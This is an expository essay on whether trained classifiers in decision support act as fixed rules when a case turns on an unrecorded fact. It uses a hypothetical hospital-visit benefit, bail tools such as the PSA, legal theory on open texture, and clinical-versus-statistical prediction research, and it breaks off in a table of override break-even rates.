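# Learned classifiers and unforeseen features of new cases in decision support

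## Factors, classifiers and features that nobody listed

Decision support is software that gives a score, a class or a draft to the person who officially makes a decision. It is used in settings such as bail courts, benefits offices, child protection and student advising. Much of this software contains a classifier, a program that assigns each case to a class (eligible or not, high risk or low) using a formula that a computer has derived from past decided cases. The classifier takes in only the facts about a case that its builders chose in advance. Lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what follows when a new case depends on a fact that nobody thought to list. The central question is whether the classifier then amounts to a fixed rule, which officials apply as written whatever else is true of the case.

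### A benefit with six conditions

A made-up example is easier to handle here than a real statute. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. The claimant must meet six conditions:

1. The claimant has reached pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
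2. The claimant has paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has capital of no more than £3,000.
6. If the patient is an in-patient, the hospital lies within a certain distance; if an out-patient, beyond that distance.

Bench-Capon chose these conditions to cover the kinds found in real legislation. Some are yes-or-no conditions, and the capital limit is a threshold. The age and distance conditions are more complicated because the effect of one fact depends on another. Sex matters only for people between 60 and 65. Living 70 miles away disqualifies an in-patient's wife but satisfies the distance condition for an out-patient's wife.

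Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, rebuilt the example with modern software and wrote the conditions as formulas, with the distance set at 50 miles:

Eligible(x) ⇔ C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ∧ C₃(x) ∧ C₄(x) ∧ C₅(x) ∧ C₆(x)

C₆(x) ⇔ (Type = in ∧ Distance < 50) ∨ (Type = out ∧ Distance ≥ 50)

The case description, x, is the full set of values on record for one claimant. The twelve values are age, sex, five yearly contributions, whether the claimant is the spouse, whether the claimant is absent from the country, capital, type of patient, and distance. Each is a factor, a feature of the case that the system records and uses as an input.

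A hypothetical claimant, not taken from Bench-Capon's paper, is 70 and meets the first five conditions. Her husband is an in-patient 30 miles away, but a flood has closed the only road, so she has to travel 90 miles each way by ferry and train to see him. None of the twelve factors concerns the state of the roads, so her values on them are those of an ordinary successful claimant.

An official who knew about the flood could consider two interpretations. "Distance" might mean distance travelled, which would put the claimant outside the limit. Or the benefit might be meant to help with the cost of visits, in which case she needs it more than most. Either answer is defensible, but nobody can weigh them without knowing about the road.

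### How a classifier gets its formula

A programmer who knew the six conditions could write them directly into the program. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) calls this approach rule-based AI and contrasts it with machine learning, which automatically finds correlations in a dataset, often to make predictions.

To apply machine learning to the benefit, someone collects past claims and turns each into a row of numbers (age 70, spouse 1, absent 0, distance 30 and so on), followed by the decision, 1 for paid and 0 for refused. Bench-Capon generated 2,400 such rows and used a neural network, which consists of layers of nodes joined by links with adjustable weights. The training program passes the numbers in a row through the layers to get a single output number, compares it with the actual decision, and adjusts the weights if the two differ. It repeats this many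 times, without being told that there is a pensionable age, and stops when the outputs are close to the decisions for enough of the rows.

The same network then takes the values of a new claim and outputs a number near 1 or near 0. Other statistical methods, such as regression, use a different formula in place of the network. But Bench-Capon and Visser point out in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems* that all these methods make the output a function of the inputs, f(x). The closed road is not one of the inputs, so it cannot change the output.

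Bench-Capon noted that the builder of a trained classifier does not need to understand the field, provided that somebody supplies the correct factors. The approach that takes the least skill, he said, is to include every available factor, but this still leaves out anything the claim form does not cover.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool for American bail hearings, shows how factors are chosen in practice. According to Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, its researchers started with nine datasets covering 1,515,051 cases and narrowed them to the 746,525 in which the defendant was released at some point before trial. The datasets held 960 potential risk factors, of which the finished tool uses nine. A Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019) reports that the researchers kept factors for their predictive ability. Advancing Pretrial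 Policy & Research's *PSA Factors and Pretrial Outcomes* lists the nine: age at arrest, whether the current offense is violent, whether another charge was pending, and six items from the defendant's record, including earlier failures to appear in court.

Courts and jails decided over the years what to record, and researchers then decided which of those features to keep. The second choice works against rare features even where somebody recorded them, because a fact that settles one case in ten thousand adds almost nothing to predictive ability across 746,525 cases, and a sensible statistician drops it.

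### Three ways to miss something

People who complain that software "missed" something about a case may mean any of three things, and the repairs are different.

The closed road is an unrecorded feature because it is relevant but the system has no input for it. More training on the same twelve factors will not help. Either somebody adds a factor or a person has to notice the problem.

Such features are fairly common in real files. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they used a program to find every small decision tree (a flowchart of simple questions) that predicted the rulings about as well as the best one. For about 18% of the rulings, every tree on the magistrate's list was wrong. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these. All 100 were explained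 by a mistake on a form, events outside the county that the database did not cover, or details that the magistrate had and the database lacked.

One defendant had missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere. The PSA, for comparison, has inputs for missed court dates but not for the reason. Two other defendants were charged with the same class of family assault, but one attack was much more violent, and the database had no column for severity. The magistrate released only the defendant in the less violent case without cash bail.

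The 18% is not a rate of unrecorded features, though. It includes some clerical errors, as well as out-of-county convictions, which mean that the system has the wrong value for a factor it does record, criminal history. It also leaves some unrecorded features out, because this kind of test would not detect one that supported the same decision as the recorded features.

An unlearned factor, by contrast, is one that the trained classifier receives as input but ignores or misuses. For example, the benefit network receives both age and sex but may still approve a man of 40 who meets the other conditions. Bench-Capon's first networks largely ignored two of the six conditions, yet got about 99% of test cases right. Better-chosen training cases can at least partly repair this fault, because the information is already in the data.

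A new case may also present an unfamiliar combination, in which every value is on record but the values rarely or never occurred together in the training cases. Suppose that every past claimant who was absent from the UK also lived more than 50 miles from the hospital, and that all the patients concerned were in-patients. Those claims failed on both absence and distance, so the files don't show which fact led to the refusals. Now a woman who lives three miles from the hospital where her husband is an in-patient goes abroad for the winter and puts in a claim. Under the conditions, she must be refused because she is absent. The classifier might refuse her, or it might pay her because she lives nearby, since either behavior is fully consistent with the past decisions.

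If the network gets her claim wrong, an unlearned factor may well be the cause, so one claim can involve both faults. They still need separate checks, and neither check would reveal the closed road. Anyone can check whether a combination is unfamiliar by comparing the claim with the training files, without examining the network. An unlearned factor is a defect in the trained network, and it can cause wrong answers even on ordinary claims.

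### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers were arguing about cases like the closed road well before anyone trained a classifier on benefit claims. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the Oxford law professor H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and around it a penumbra of debatable cases, and that nature and human invention keep producing new ones. Somebody has to decide the cases in the penumbra, because the meaning of the word "vehicle" does not settle them.

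Hart later called this property open texture, meaning that the application of a legal term to unforeseen cases is not settled in advance. The chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* in his book *The Concept of Law* (1961) traces it to two handicaps. Lawmakers do not know what facts the future will bring, and so they have not fully decided what they want. When they banned cars, they decided that quiet in the park matters more than driving there, but not whether it matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because nobody had thought of one.

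Hart wrote that people could make a rule for everything beforehand if the world had only a finite number of features and they knew every way these could combine. His two conditions correspond fairly closely to the unrecorded feature and the unfamiliar combination.

Hart also described formalism, in which lawyers pick certain features of the plain case and treat them as necessary and sufficient for a rule to apply, whatever other features a new case has. This makes decisions predictable, but it also means that people decide future cases before they know what those cases involve. Hart did not think that all rules work this way. A promise to visit a friend gives way when someone else falls dangerously ill, yet there is still a rule that people should keep promises. A rule can therefore end in "unless" without a complete list of exceptions.

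The American legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that Hart had conceded too little. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park, and asked whether the truck belongs to the core or to the penumbra. It is clearly a vehicle in ordinary usage, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off upright at 3 a.m. while he waits for a late train. Another settles down with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the first man slept, but the law was meant to stop people like the second. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell what a rule covers without asking what it is for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reads Fuller as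 attacking the idea that language alone fixes the core, and as having little quarrel with the penumbra.

The pensioner's claim resembles Fuller's truck more than Hart's toy car. Thirty miles is far from the 50-mile line, and none of the recorded values is borderline. Bench-Capon and Visser write that people who build legal software usually let the program handle easy cases and leave hard ones to lawyers. This approach would treat her claim as easy, but Bench-Capon and Visser object that sorting easy cases from hard ones is itself difficult.

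An unlisted feature can still affect the result in one way, through the user. In some systems the user settles open-textured questions, such as whether a claimant had good cause for a late claim, while filling in the inputs. A clerk who heard about the flood could type 90 into the distance box instead of 30. The formula would then account for the road, but only through the clerk's judgment about what the box means.

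Lawmakers who expect surprises can also write a looser law. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) gives a ban on driving above 25 miles an hour as an example of a rule, and a ban on driving at excessive speed in bad weather as an example of a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by timing, since a rule gets its content before people act and a standard gets it afterwards. Rules tend to cover some cases they should not and miss others they should cover. If the sixth condition required only that the hospital be "a reasonable journey away", the flood would count.

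Discretion makes decisions less consistent. Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases across the Harris County magistrates, who had wide discretion, and found that the same magistrate ruled the same way in similar cases 76% of the time. Across different magistrates the figure was about 55%, not much better than a coin toss. The cases were matched only on recorded factors, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between them.

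Some legal scholars have predicted that the distinction will disappear once algorithms can take every circumstance into account. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* reports this prediction and expresses doubt about it. The prediction fails for a classifier with twelve inputs, because such a classifier can't take every circumstance into account.

### Support and automation

Whether this harms the pensioner depends on how the output is used. In automated decision-making, the output takes effect by itself, so a number near 1 triggers a payment. In decision support, the number goes to an official, who can hear about the flood and decide differently. A human decision that differs from the output is called an override.

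The PSA is a decision support tool. It predicts failure to appear, new arrest and new violent arrest, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* says judges should weigh these predictions along with other information. California Courts' *The Public Safety Assessment* likewise says that a judge will always make the final decision. Both documents describe how the tool should work, but an official who approves every output without opening the file has effectively automated the decision.

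Writers take four views of cases like the pensioner's. Some hold that a classifier with a fixed list of factors is a fixed rule, however complicated its formula. Others, drawing on psychology, accept that formulas miss things but argue that decisive unlisted facts are rare, and that people allowed to override a formula do more harm than the missing facts would. A third group argues that builders can revise the list as surprises turn up. A fourth would treat every output as a proposal that a person must review before it takes effect. Much of the disagreement is about questions researchers can test: whether classifiers learn even the factors they are given, whether software can detect unfamiliar cases and pass them to a person, whether language models that read the whole file make the exceptions a fixed list would miss, and whether human reviewers notice a fact such as the closed road when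 the software shows a confident yes.

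## The view that a classifier with fixed factors is a fixed rule

Some people consider a classifier with fixed factors to be a fixed rule, like a speed limit, even if it combines hundreds of factors in a formula that nobody can read. Their argument has a formal part, about what any function of the recorded factors can do, and a legal part, about how courts and events keep producing features that no past file contains. The formal part is short and correct, so the disagreement is about how much it proves.

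### One description, one answer

Write a case as a pair (x, u), where x is the case description and u is an unrecorded feature such as the state of the road. The right answer may depend on both, but the output depends on x alone. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Two claims with the same x get the same output, f(x), whatever u is in each.
2. If u makes "pay" right for one claim and "refuse" right for the other, f(x) is wrong for one of them.
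3. Suppose that a share p of all claims with description x have a feature that reverses the usual right answer. A classifier that gives the usual answer errs on the share p. A classifier that gives the opposite answer errs on the rest, 1 − p.
4. These are the only two answers, so every classifier errs on at least min(p, 1 − p) of the claims, the smaller of the two shares.

Suppose the agency has settled the flooded pensioner's case by deciding that "distance" in the hospital benefit means the distance a claimant has to travel. Take 100 claims that are identical on all twelve factors, each with an in-patient husband 30 miles away. For four of the claimants, a flood has made the journey 90 miles, so the agency should refuse them. A classifier that pays all 100 makes four errors, which is the minimum, and one that refuses all 100 makes 96. The classifier that pays them all has an accuracy of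 96% on the whole group but zero on the four claims affected by the flood.

Answering at random does not help. If the program pays each claimant with probability q, its expected error rate is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), a weighted average of p and 1 − p, which is never below the smaller of the two. A program that refused a random 4% of the claimants, to match the true share, would make 7.68 errors on average, because it would usually refuse the wrong people.

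Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach the Bayes error. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) gives the general formula:

E[1 − max p(y | x)]

The formula subtracts the probability of each description's most common right answer from one, then averages the results over the descriptions. With two possible answers, the quantity inside the brackets is min(p, 1 − p).

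More data of the same kind only improves the estimate of p. A file of 100 past claims might contain two exceptions or seven. A file of a million would contain about 40,000, and the agency would know the share of exceptions almost exactly, but not which of the next 100 claimants will be exceptions. A larger network can represent more complicated functions of x, which is useful where factors interact, as type of patient and distance do. But any function of x has a single value at a given x, so even a perfect scoring program would give all 100 claimants the same score of 0.96.

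Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, use a version of the argument for numerical outcomes:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The left side is the average squared error when f predicts an outcome Y from features X. The first term on the right, irreducible error, is the spread of outcomes among people with the same values on every feature. The second term, learning error, is the gap between the prediction and the true average for those people. A table in an earlier version of the paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), shows that the number of training cases and the learning method affect only learning error. Researchers can reduce irreducible error only by changing the features or the outcome.

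"Irreducible" is a slightly misleading word here. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) explains that the standard textbook term covers errors that nobody can eliminate given current models and current information. In the example, adding a box to the claim form for the length of the actual journey would eliminate all four errors.

The bound also applies to people who have only the form. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) gives two reasons why an expert might still add something to an algorithm. The expert may have information that the inputs do not contain, or may use a decision rule that the chosen type of model cannot represent. A larger model might be able to represent the rule, but it would still lack the information.

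Lundberg and colleagues studied what a long list of features leaves out. Hundreds of researchers had already tried to predict the school grades of American 15-year-olds from 12,942 features recorded between birth and age nine, with 2,121 children as training cases. The best attempt scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction. Lundberg's team then interviewed 40 of the families, without telling each family's main interviewer the predicted or actual grades.

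One girl, whom the paper calls Lola, had a grade average of 3.75 against a prediction of 3.04. While her mother was dabbling in illegal activities, an elderly neighbor got Lola ready for school each morning, a kind of help the survey had not measured. Another girl, Hennessey, had an average of 1.25 against a prediction of 2.71. She had answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. That answer did not show that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Coarse categories can omit a relevant difference, just as a missing factor does.

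These explanations are retrospective, and the researchers offer them as possibilities. The score of 0.19 also can't be attributed to unrecorded features alone. Some of the shortfall is learning error, since 2,121 cases are few for 12,942 features, and some comes from events after age nine. Predicting a teenager's grades is also harder than deciding whether a claim meets six conditions. Still, the interviewers found different facts in different families, not a small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. This is what one would expect if decisive features are mostly particular to the case.

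An agency cannot determine how large p is from any of this. If the correct decision depends on an unlisted fact in one claim in 10,000, the best classifier can get the other 9,999 right.

### Rules that cover too much and too little

A classifier is not a rule merely because it must err on some cases, since people err too. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalization with a justification behind it, an account that lets us test the comparison. The justification for a minimum driving age of 16 is that only responsible people should drive, and age is an imperfect sign of responsibility. The rule covers too much, because it keeps careful 15-year-olds off the road, and too little, because it lets reckless 17-year-olds drive. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear. Schauer adds that even a rule that fits its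 justification perfectly may fit badly in a situation nobody could have imagined when it was written.

All generalizations have this defect, including mere rules of thumb. Rules differ from rules of thumb in how officials respond to a bad fit. Officials may apply the generalization's justification and let the guide dog in, or they may treat the generalization as a reason in itself and keep the dog out. Schauer calls a generalization treated in the second way entrenched. On this view, being a rule is a status that a generalization has when decision-makers entrench it, and it is a matter of degree. Rules constrain more when their categories are larger and when officials are less willing to consider the justification behind them.

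Much of this applies to a trained classifier. It treats all claims with the same twelve values as one category and gives them the same answer, which can be wrong for some of them given the benefit's purpose. The calculation also has no step for considering that purpose, since the training rows contain only values and decisions.

A classifier is less like a rule than Schauer's examples are, though, because its categories are smaller. The driving-age rule sorts everyone into two groups by a single fact. A classifier with twelve factors, several of them numerical, sorts claimants into a very large number of small groups, so each group can fit the purpose more closely.

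Calling a classifier a fixed rule is also incomplete, in Schauer's terms, without saying how an office uses it, because the formal argument settles the output but not the decision. The same network, with the same weights, could be a rule in one office and a rule of thumb in another. If payment follows automatically from the output, the agency has entrenched the output completely. If an official reads the output as a hint and then decides by the purpose of the benefit, the agency has not entrenched it at all.

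Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, makes a similar distinction. Strandburg calls automated assessment "utterly rule-like" but points out that lawmakers can combine it with judgment. Many American drunk-driving laws, for instance, require a finding of intoxication above a certain blood alcohol level and leave lower levels to case-by-case judgment. Strandburg worries that officials cannot sensibly depart from an output if they cannot tell whether the tool took a circumstance into account. This problem is serious for recorded factors whose weights officials cannot read, but less so for the flooded road, because an official with the list of twelve factors can see that none concerns roads.

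Schauer does not use "rule" as a criticism. DeCew notes in a review of *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the book-length version of the account, that Schauer does not consider rules defective for covering too much or too little, although counterexamples raise the question of whether to revise them. Schauer defends rules as a way to allocate power among decision-makers. An agency might want a classifier because it takes some decisions away from clerks, but it would then have to accept some wrong answers.

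### Features that arrive with the case

The legal versions of the argument include the further point that a relevant feature may be missing from past files because it did not exist, or did not matter, when officials decided those cases.

Bench-Capon, who invented the hospital benefit, later argued on these grounds against predicting legal decisions from past ones. A learning program looks for what past decisions have in common. A court deciding a hard case makes a rule that also constrains later cases. It may widen or narrow an existing feature, or distinguish the earlier cases by introducing a new feature that their judges may never have considered. A program can therefore find the true pattern in past decisions without finding the rule that the court applies next.

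Suppose a tribunal, rather than the agency, had settled the meaning of "distance" when the flooded pensioner appealed. Officials would have had no reason to record journeys before the ruling, so thousands of old files would lack a fact that the law now required, and no analysis of those files could supply it.

Bench-Capon also objected to scoring legal programs by percentages. One program was considered a success for predicting rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy, but no agency could knowingly adopt a system that would get a fifth of its legal decisions wrong. A judge's new rule, by contrast, succeeds by surviving appeal and winning acceptance. The decisions available in large numbers may also be poor training data. Bench-Capon pointed to Dutch experiments that suggested an error rate above 20% in welfare decisions, and a classifier trained on such decisions may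 learn the errors along with the law.

The argument works best for higher courts, which have the authority to change the law. Clerks who process routine claims rarely introduce new features, so past claims are a fair guide to what the next clerk will do. Once a court has ruled, though, past claims are a worse guide to what the clerk should do.

Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, makes a broader argument about legal norms and policies written as computer code. Hildebrandt notes that this code can use the output of learned models, although software that predicts judgments is not the chapter's main target. For example, a benefits system might stop payments to anyone a fraud model flags, and somebody has to set the threshold for a flag in advance.

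A court can use the open texture of written law when an unexpected case arrives, but a programmer has to remove the ambiguity beforehand. In Hildebrandt's phrases, code "scales the past", because it applies insights from earlier decisions to later cases and cannot go beyond them. It also "freezes the future", because it cannot adapt to circumstances nobody foresaw.

According to Hildebrandt, machine learning does not avoid this, because nobody can train an algorithm on future data. Anyone who uses the method has to assume that future cases will follow roughly the same distribution as past cases. Hildebrandt thinks this assumption is false, partly because people react to predictions. In the benefit example, claimants who learned that an address 49 miles from the hospital led to payment might start giving a relative's address.

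An agency can amend a program much as a legislature can amend a statute, so "freezes" is too strong if it means that nobody can change the code. Code and statute differ more in who can respond to something unforeseen, and how soon. A tribunal can apply the word "distance" to a closed road while the claimant is in the room, but if code makes the decision, she has to wait for a programmer unless she can contest the output before someone with power to set it aside. Hildebrandt insists that such a challenge be possible, and lists unreasonableness and the circumstances of the case among the possible grounds.

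Fagan and Levmore (2019) reach a more limited conclusion in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion*. Many people expect machine learning to move the law from standards toward rules, because it could produce finely tuned rules with fewer errors. Fagan and Levmore accept this where measurement is straightforward and prediction is accurate. But when new variables appear over time, they argue, the future is unlike the past, machine learning loses its advantage, and a looser standard can do better. They apply this to bail and sentencing, and argue that a person and a program together can outperform the program alone. By this test, the hospital benefit could keep its 50-mile limit if journeys rarely change, but "a reasonable journey" would be the better wording if floods and closures are common.

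In *The Un-Modeled World*, Fagan (2022) explains the reasoning with two conditions from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. A machine can learn only if there is a regularity to find and that regularity recurs in a sufficiently similar context. Fagan imagines the Go champion Ke Jie changing the rules so that players can capture pieces only at the edges of the board. Ke would easily beat the program AlphaGo until it had retrained. Fagan argues that adding variables for every possible future would not help, because a computation needs its input first and a truly spontaneous act provides none. Machine learning should therefore do well in static areas of law and badly in open, fast-moving ones.

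The pensioner's claim, by contrast, depends on a flood, an ordinary event that the agency could have recorded as soon as it happened. Forms have gaps of this kind even in the most static areas of law.

### What proxies, weights and retraining can repair

A recorded factor can sometimes stand in for a missing one. Suppose the claim form also asks for the claimant's district. Five of the 100 claimants live in the flooded valley, and the closed road affects four of them. With enough similar claims to learn from, a classifier could refuse everyone in the valley and pay everyone else. It would then make one error instead of four, by refusing the valley claimant whose own road is open.

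The bound still holds after the new factor splits one description into two. Because p is 4/5 in the valley and zero elsewhere, the minimum is one error among the five valley claims and none among the other 95. Lundberg and colleagues state more generally that an unmeasured feature adds to irreducible error to the degree that it is independent of the measured features and relevant to many outcomes.

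Stand-ins like this help the classifier with features that recur and leave a pattern in the files, but a first flood leaves no pattern. Stand-ins also go out of date, since the classifier would still refuse valley claimants after the road reopened. They make an official's job harder too. An official can see from the list of inputs that no factor concerns roads, but not that the district factor stands in for them, and so may count the flood twice when correcting for it.

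Defenders of classifiers can also point out that a rule often has a single trigger, whereas a classifier weighs many factors. A rule that denies release to anyone who has ever missed a court date treats one absence ten years ago the same as five last year. A classifier that receives the number and dates of the absences can score these defendants differently. Strandburg agrees that learned models can be more nuanced about known features than conventional rules are, and this removes much crude error.

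Adding features does not turn a generalization into an individual assessment, though. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a skilled driver who pays more for insurance because other owners of red sports cars have more accidents. If the driver installs a device that records how the car is driven, the price may become fairer, but only because the insurer can now compare this driver with others whose recordings look similar. The groups also cannot shrink forever. Lundberg and colleagues note that if each of the 12,942 survey features had only two possible values, there would be more combinations than people who have ever lived. Most combinations would then have no past cases.

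A classifier also cannot weigh a fact that is not among its inputs, such as the Texas defendant being in custody elsewhere on his court date. The same chapter describes an automated system that assessed ill people for a state-provided caregiver. The system had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. Changing the weight on "foot problems" would not have corrected this.

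Retraining is a better answer, at least when the law changes its treatment of a recorded factor. If Parliament raised the benefit's capital limit from £3,000 to £5,000, the old classifier would wrongly refuse people with £4,000. But the right decision would still be the same for everyone with a given description, so a classifier retrained on enough new decisions could get all these claims right. It would still fail in the closed-road case, where claims with the same description need different decisions, unless somebody also added a factor.

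The classifier does not change between revisions. A speed limit is likewise a fixed rule even if the council can change it next year, and the pensioner needs an answer now. Hildebrandt argues that even when a system learns continuously from incoming data, somebody must still specify how it will respond, for example by setting thresholds. The people who choose the features then gain much of the power to interpret the law.

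Retraining also requires new data. A Go program can generate its own by playing against itself as soon as a programmer enters the new rules, but a benefits agency has to wait for people to decide claims. If the agency has let the classifier decide them, the new files contain the classifier's own answers, and retraining on them would teach the next version to pay all 100 claimants again, including the four whose road is closed.

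## The view that missed features are rare and overrides cost more

Psychologists who compare formulas with human judgment generally accept that a formula gets some cases wrong because it lacks a relevant fact, but many doubt that letting people correct it will help. An official who is allowed to override the output for the flooded pensioner may also override it for claimants with nothing unusual about them, and the new mistakes could outnumber the corrections.

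### The professor in a hip cast

The American psychologist Paul Meehl set out the problem in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He distinguished clinical prediction, in which a person such as a psychiatrist or parole board member weighs the evidence mentally, from statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines it.

Meehl imagined a sociologist whose formula predicts whether people will go to the movies on a given night. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, retell the example with a professor whose probability of going on Friday is 0.84. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Sticking with the formula would be absurd. Psychologists now use the name "broken-leg case" for any case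 with a rare, decisive fact that the formula does not contain.

Grove and Meehl took such facts seriously even though they are rare. A wrong prediction still matters to the patient, and many different rare facts could together affect a sizable group. But they thought most of the exceptions people want to make are unlike the professor's. Anyone can see a hip cast, and everyone knows how it limits movement. A parole board that rejects a formula's prediction because a prisoner seems to have a supportive family may be wrong both about the family and about how much a supportive family reduces crime.

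The pensioner's claim is closer to the professor's case. An official can check whether the road is closed, and once the agency has decided that "distance" means distance travelled, the effect on her claim is certain. The Texas defendant who missed court because he was in custody elsewhere falls in between. Jail records can confirm why he was absent, but not that he will come to court next time.

### What the comparisons found

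Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues (2008), in *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)*, count 20 studies in Meehl's 1954 review. According to Grove and Meehl, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every one. Meehl originally scored one study for the clinicians, but it contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. Katsikopoulos and colleagues list a 1989 review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl among several later reviews that confirmed the conclusion.

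In an early study of this kind, published in 1943, Sarbin compared college counselors' predictions of new students' grades with those of a formula that used only an aptitude score and the high school record. The counselors had both of these, along with other test results, notes from a preliminary interview, and an eight-page form that covered such matters as hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. They then interviewed the student themselves. This put them in a good position to discover broken legs, but they did only about as well as the formula for women and worse for men.

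Grove and four colleagues later gathered 136 studies, published from the 1920s onward, that compared human and mechanical predictions with actual outcomes. The subjects included medical diagnosis, parole violations and business failures. The team took the median difference within each study and counted the two methods as roughly equal if it was smaller than the gap between 50% and 60% correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, people did better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. The eight studies in which people did better had no obvious feature in common, and experience made little or no difference to how well people did against the formula.

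In most of these studies, people had all the formula's information and more, and the reverse never occurred. Grove and Meehl regard this as a bias in favor of people, which makes their poor results more telling. Katsikopoulos and colleagues think the extra information was also a disadvantage, at least in the studies Meehl reviewed. The formulas often received a short list of preselected predictors, while the clinicians had to find the relevant facts in a much larger collection. An official with a thick case file has the same difficulty, so the objection explains the result but doesn't make it less relevant to decision support.

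Katsikopoulos and colleagues also report that people fell further behind the formula when their extra information came from interviews, and that medical data narrowed the gap. This fits Grove and Meehl's account of the hip cast, since a medical finding is usually easier to verify than an impression from a conversation.

Much of this evidence is old. In a survey of systematic reviews, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that two thirds of the underlying studies of risk judgments dated from the 1980s or earlier, and that 89% had serious methodological limitations. Many of the studies used court or administrative decisions as a stand-in for people's predictions, which is a defect because a judge may detain someone without predicting that they will commit a crime.

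A newer meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), avoids some of these problems. It included only studies that directly compared the tools with unstructured judgments, and covered 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgments. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgments did, and the result held after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies.

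### From losing comparisons to bad overrides

Grove and Meehl used simple arithmetic to draw a conclusion about overrides from these comparisons. When the person and the formula agree on a yes-or-no prediction, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If the person is less accurate overall, the person must have been wrong in more than half of those cases.

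The argument is valid, but it applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. If people and the formula tied exactly in a study, each would have been right in half of their disagreements. Nearly half of the 136 studies were approximate ties, so in those studies people's departures from the formula did little harm on average, though they presumably took more time.

People also often disagree with a formula when no supposed broken leg is involved, because they give the same facts different weights or change their weights from one day to the next. Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a formula to each clinician's ratings. Every formula predicted the actual diagnoses better than the clinician whose ratings it was based on, because it applied the same weights every time.

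Grove and Meehl acknowledged that this leaves a gap in their case. Deliberate broken-leg overrides might be right more often than not, while a larger number of errors in weighing ordinary facts hides their benefit. Telling people to stop making exceptions could then reduce accuracy, because it would remove the useful overrides and leave the weighing errors. They knew of no study that had tested this. If research confirmed it, they would teach clinicians to follow the formula in general and set a high threshold for departing from it.

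The comparisons are thus good evidence against asking officials to reweigh age, income or past offenses, but weaker evidence against letting them override the formula because of a specific, checkable fact that it lacks. Later researchers have studied overrides directly, including overrides by bail judges.

### How many overrides are too many

A made-up example shows how high the threshold needs to be. Suppose a classifier handles 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers. In 10 cases, an unrecorded feature makes its answer wrong. It gets 80% of the other 990 right, so without review it is right in 792 cases.

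A reviewer corrects 8 of the 10 but also overrides a share a of the ordinary cases at random. With only two answers, an override always turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Of every 10 random overrides, 8 on average spoil a right answer and 2 correct a wrong one, a net loss of 6. The reviewer breaks even when this loss cancels the 8 corrections:

990 × a × 0.6 = 8, so a ≈ 1.35%

This amounts to about 13 ordinary cases. A reviewer who instead overrides 5% of ordinary cases, or about 50, loses roughly 30 right answers and gains 8, so overall accuracy falls from 79.2% to 77.0%.

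At the break-even point, the reviewer makes about 21 overrides, and half of them are right. The right ones are the 8 corrections plus two or three lucky guesses. As in Grove and Meehl's test, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table below, each row changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Situation | Break-even rate of random overrides |
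|---|---|
| Original example | 1.35% |
| Reviewer corrects only 4 of the 10 missed features | 0.67% |
| Classifier is right in 95% of ordinary cases | 0.90% |
| Classifier is right in 60% of ordinary cases | 4.0% |
| Missed features affect 100 cases, and the reviewer corrects 80 | 14.8% |
| Each missed-feature error does 10 times the harm of an ordinary error | 13.5% |

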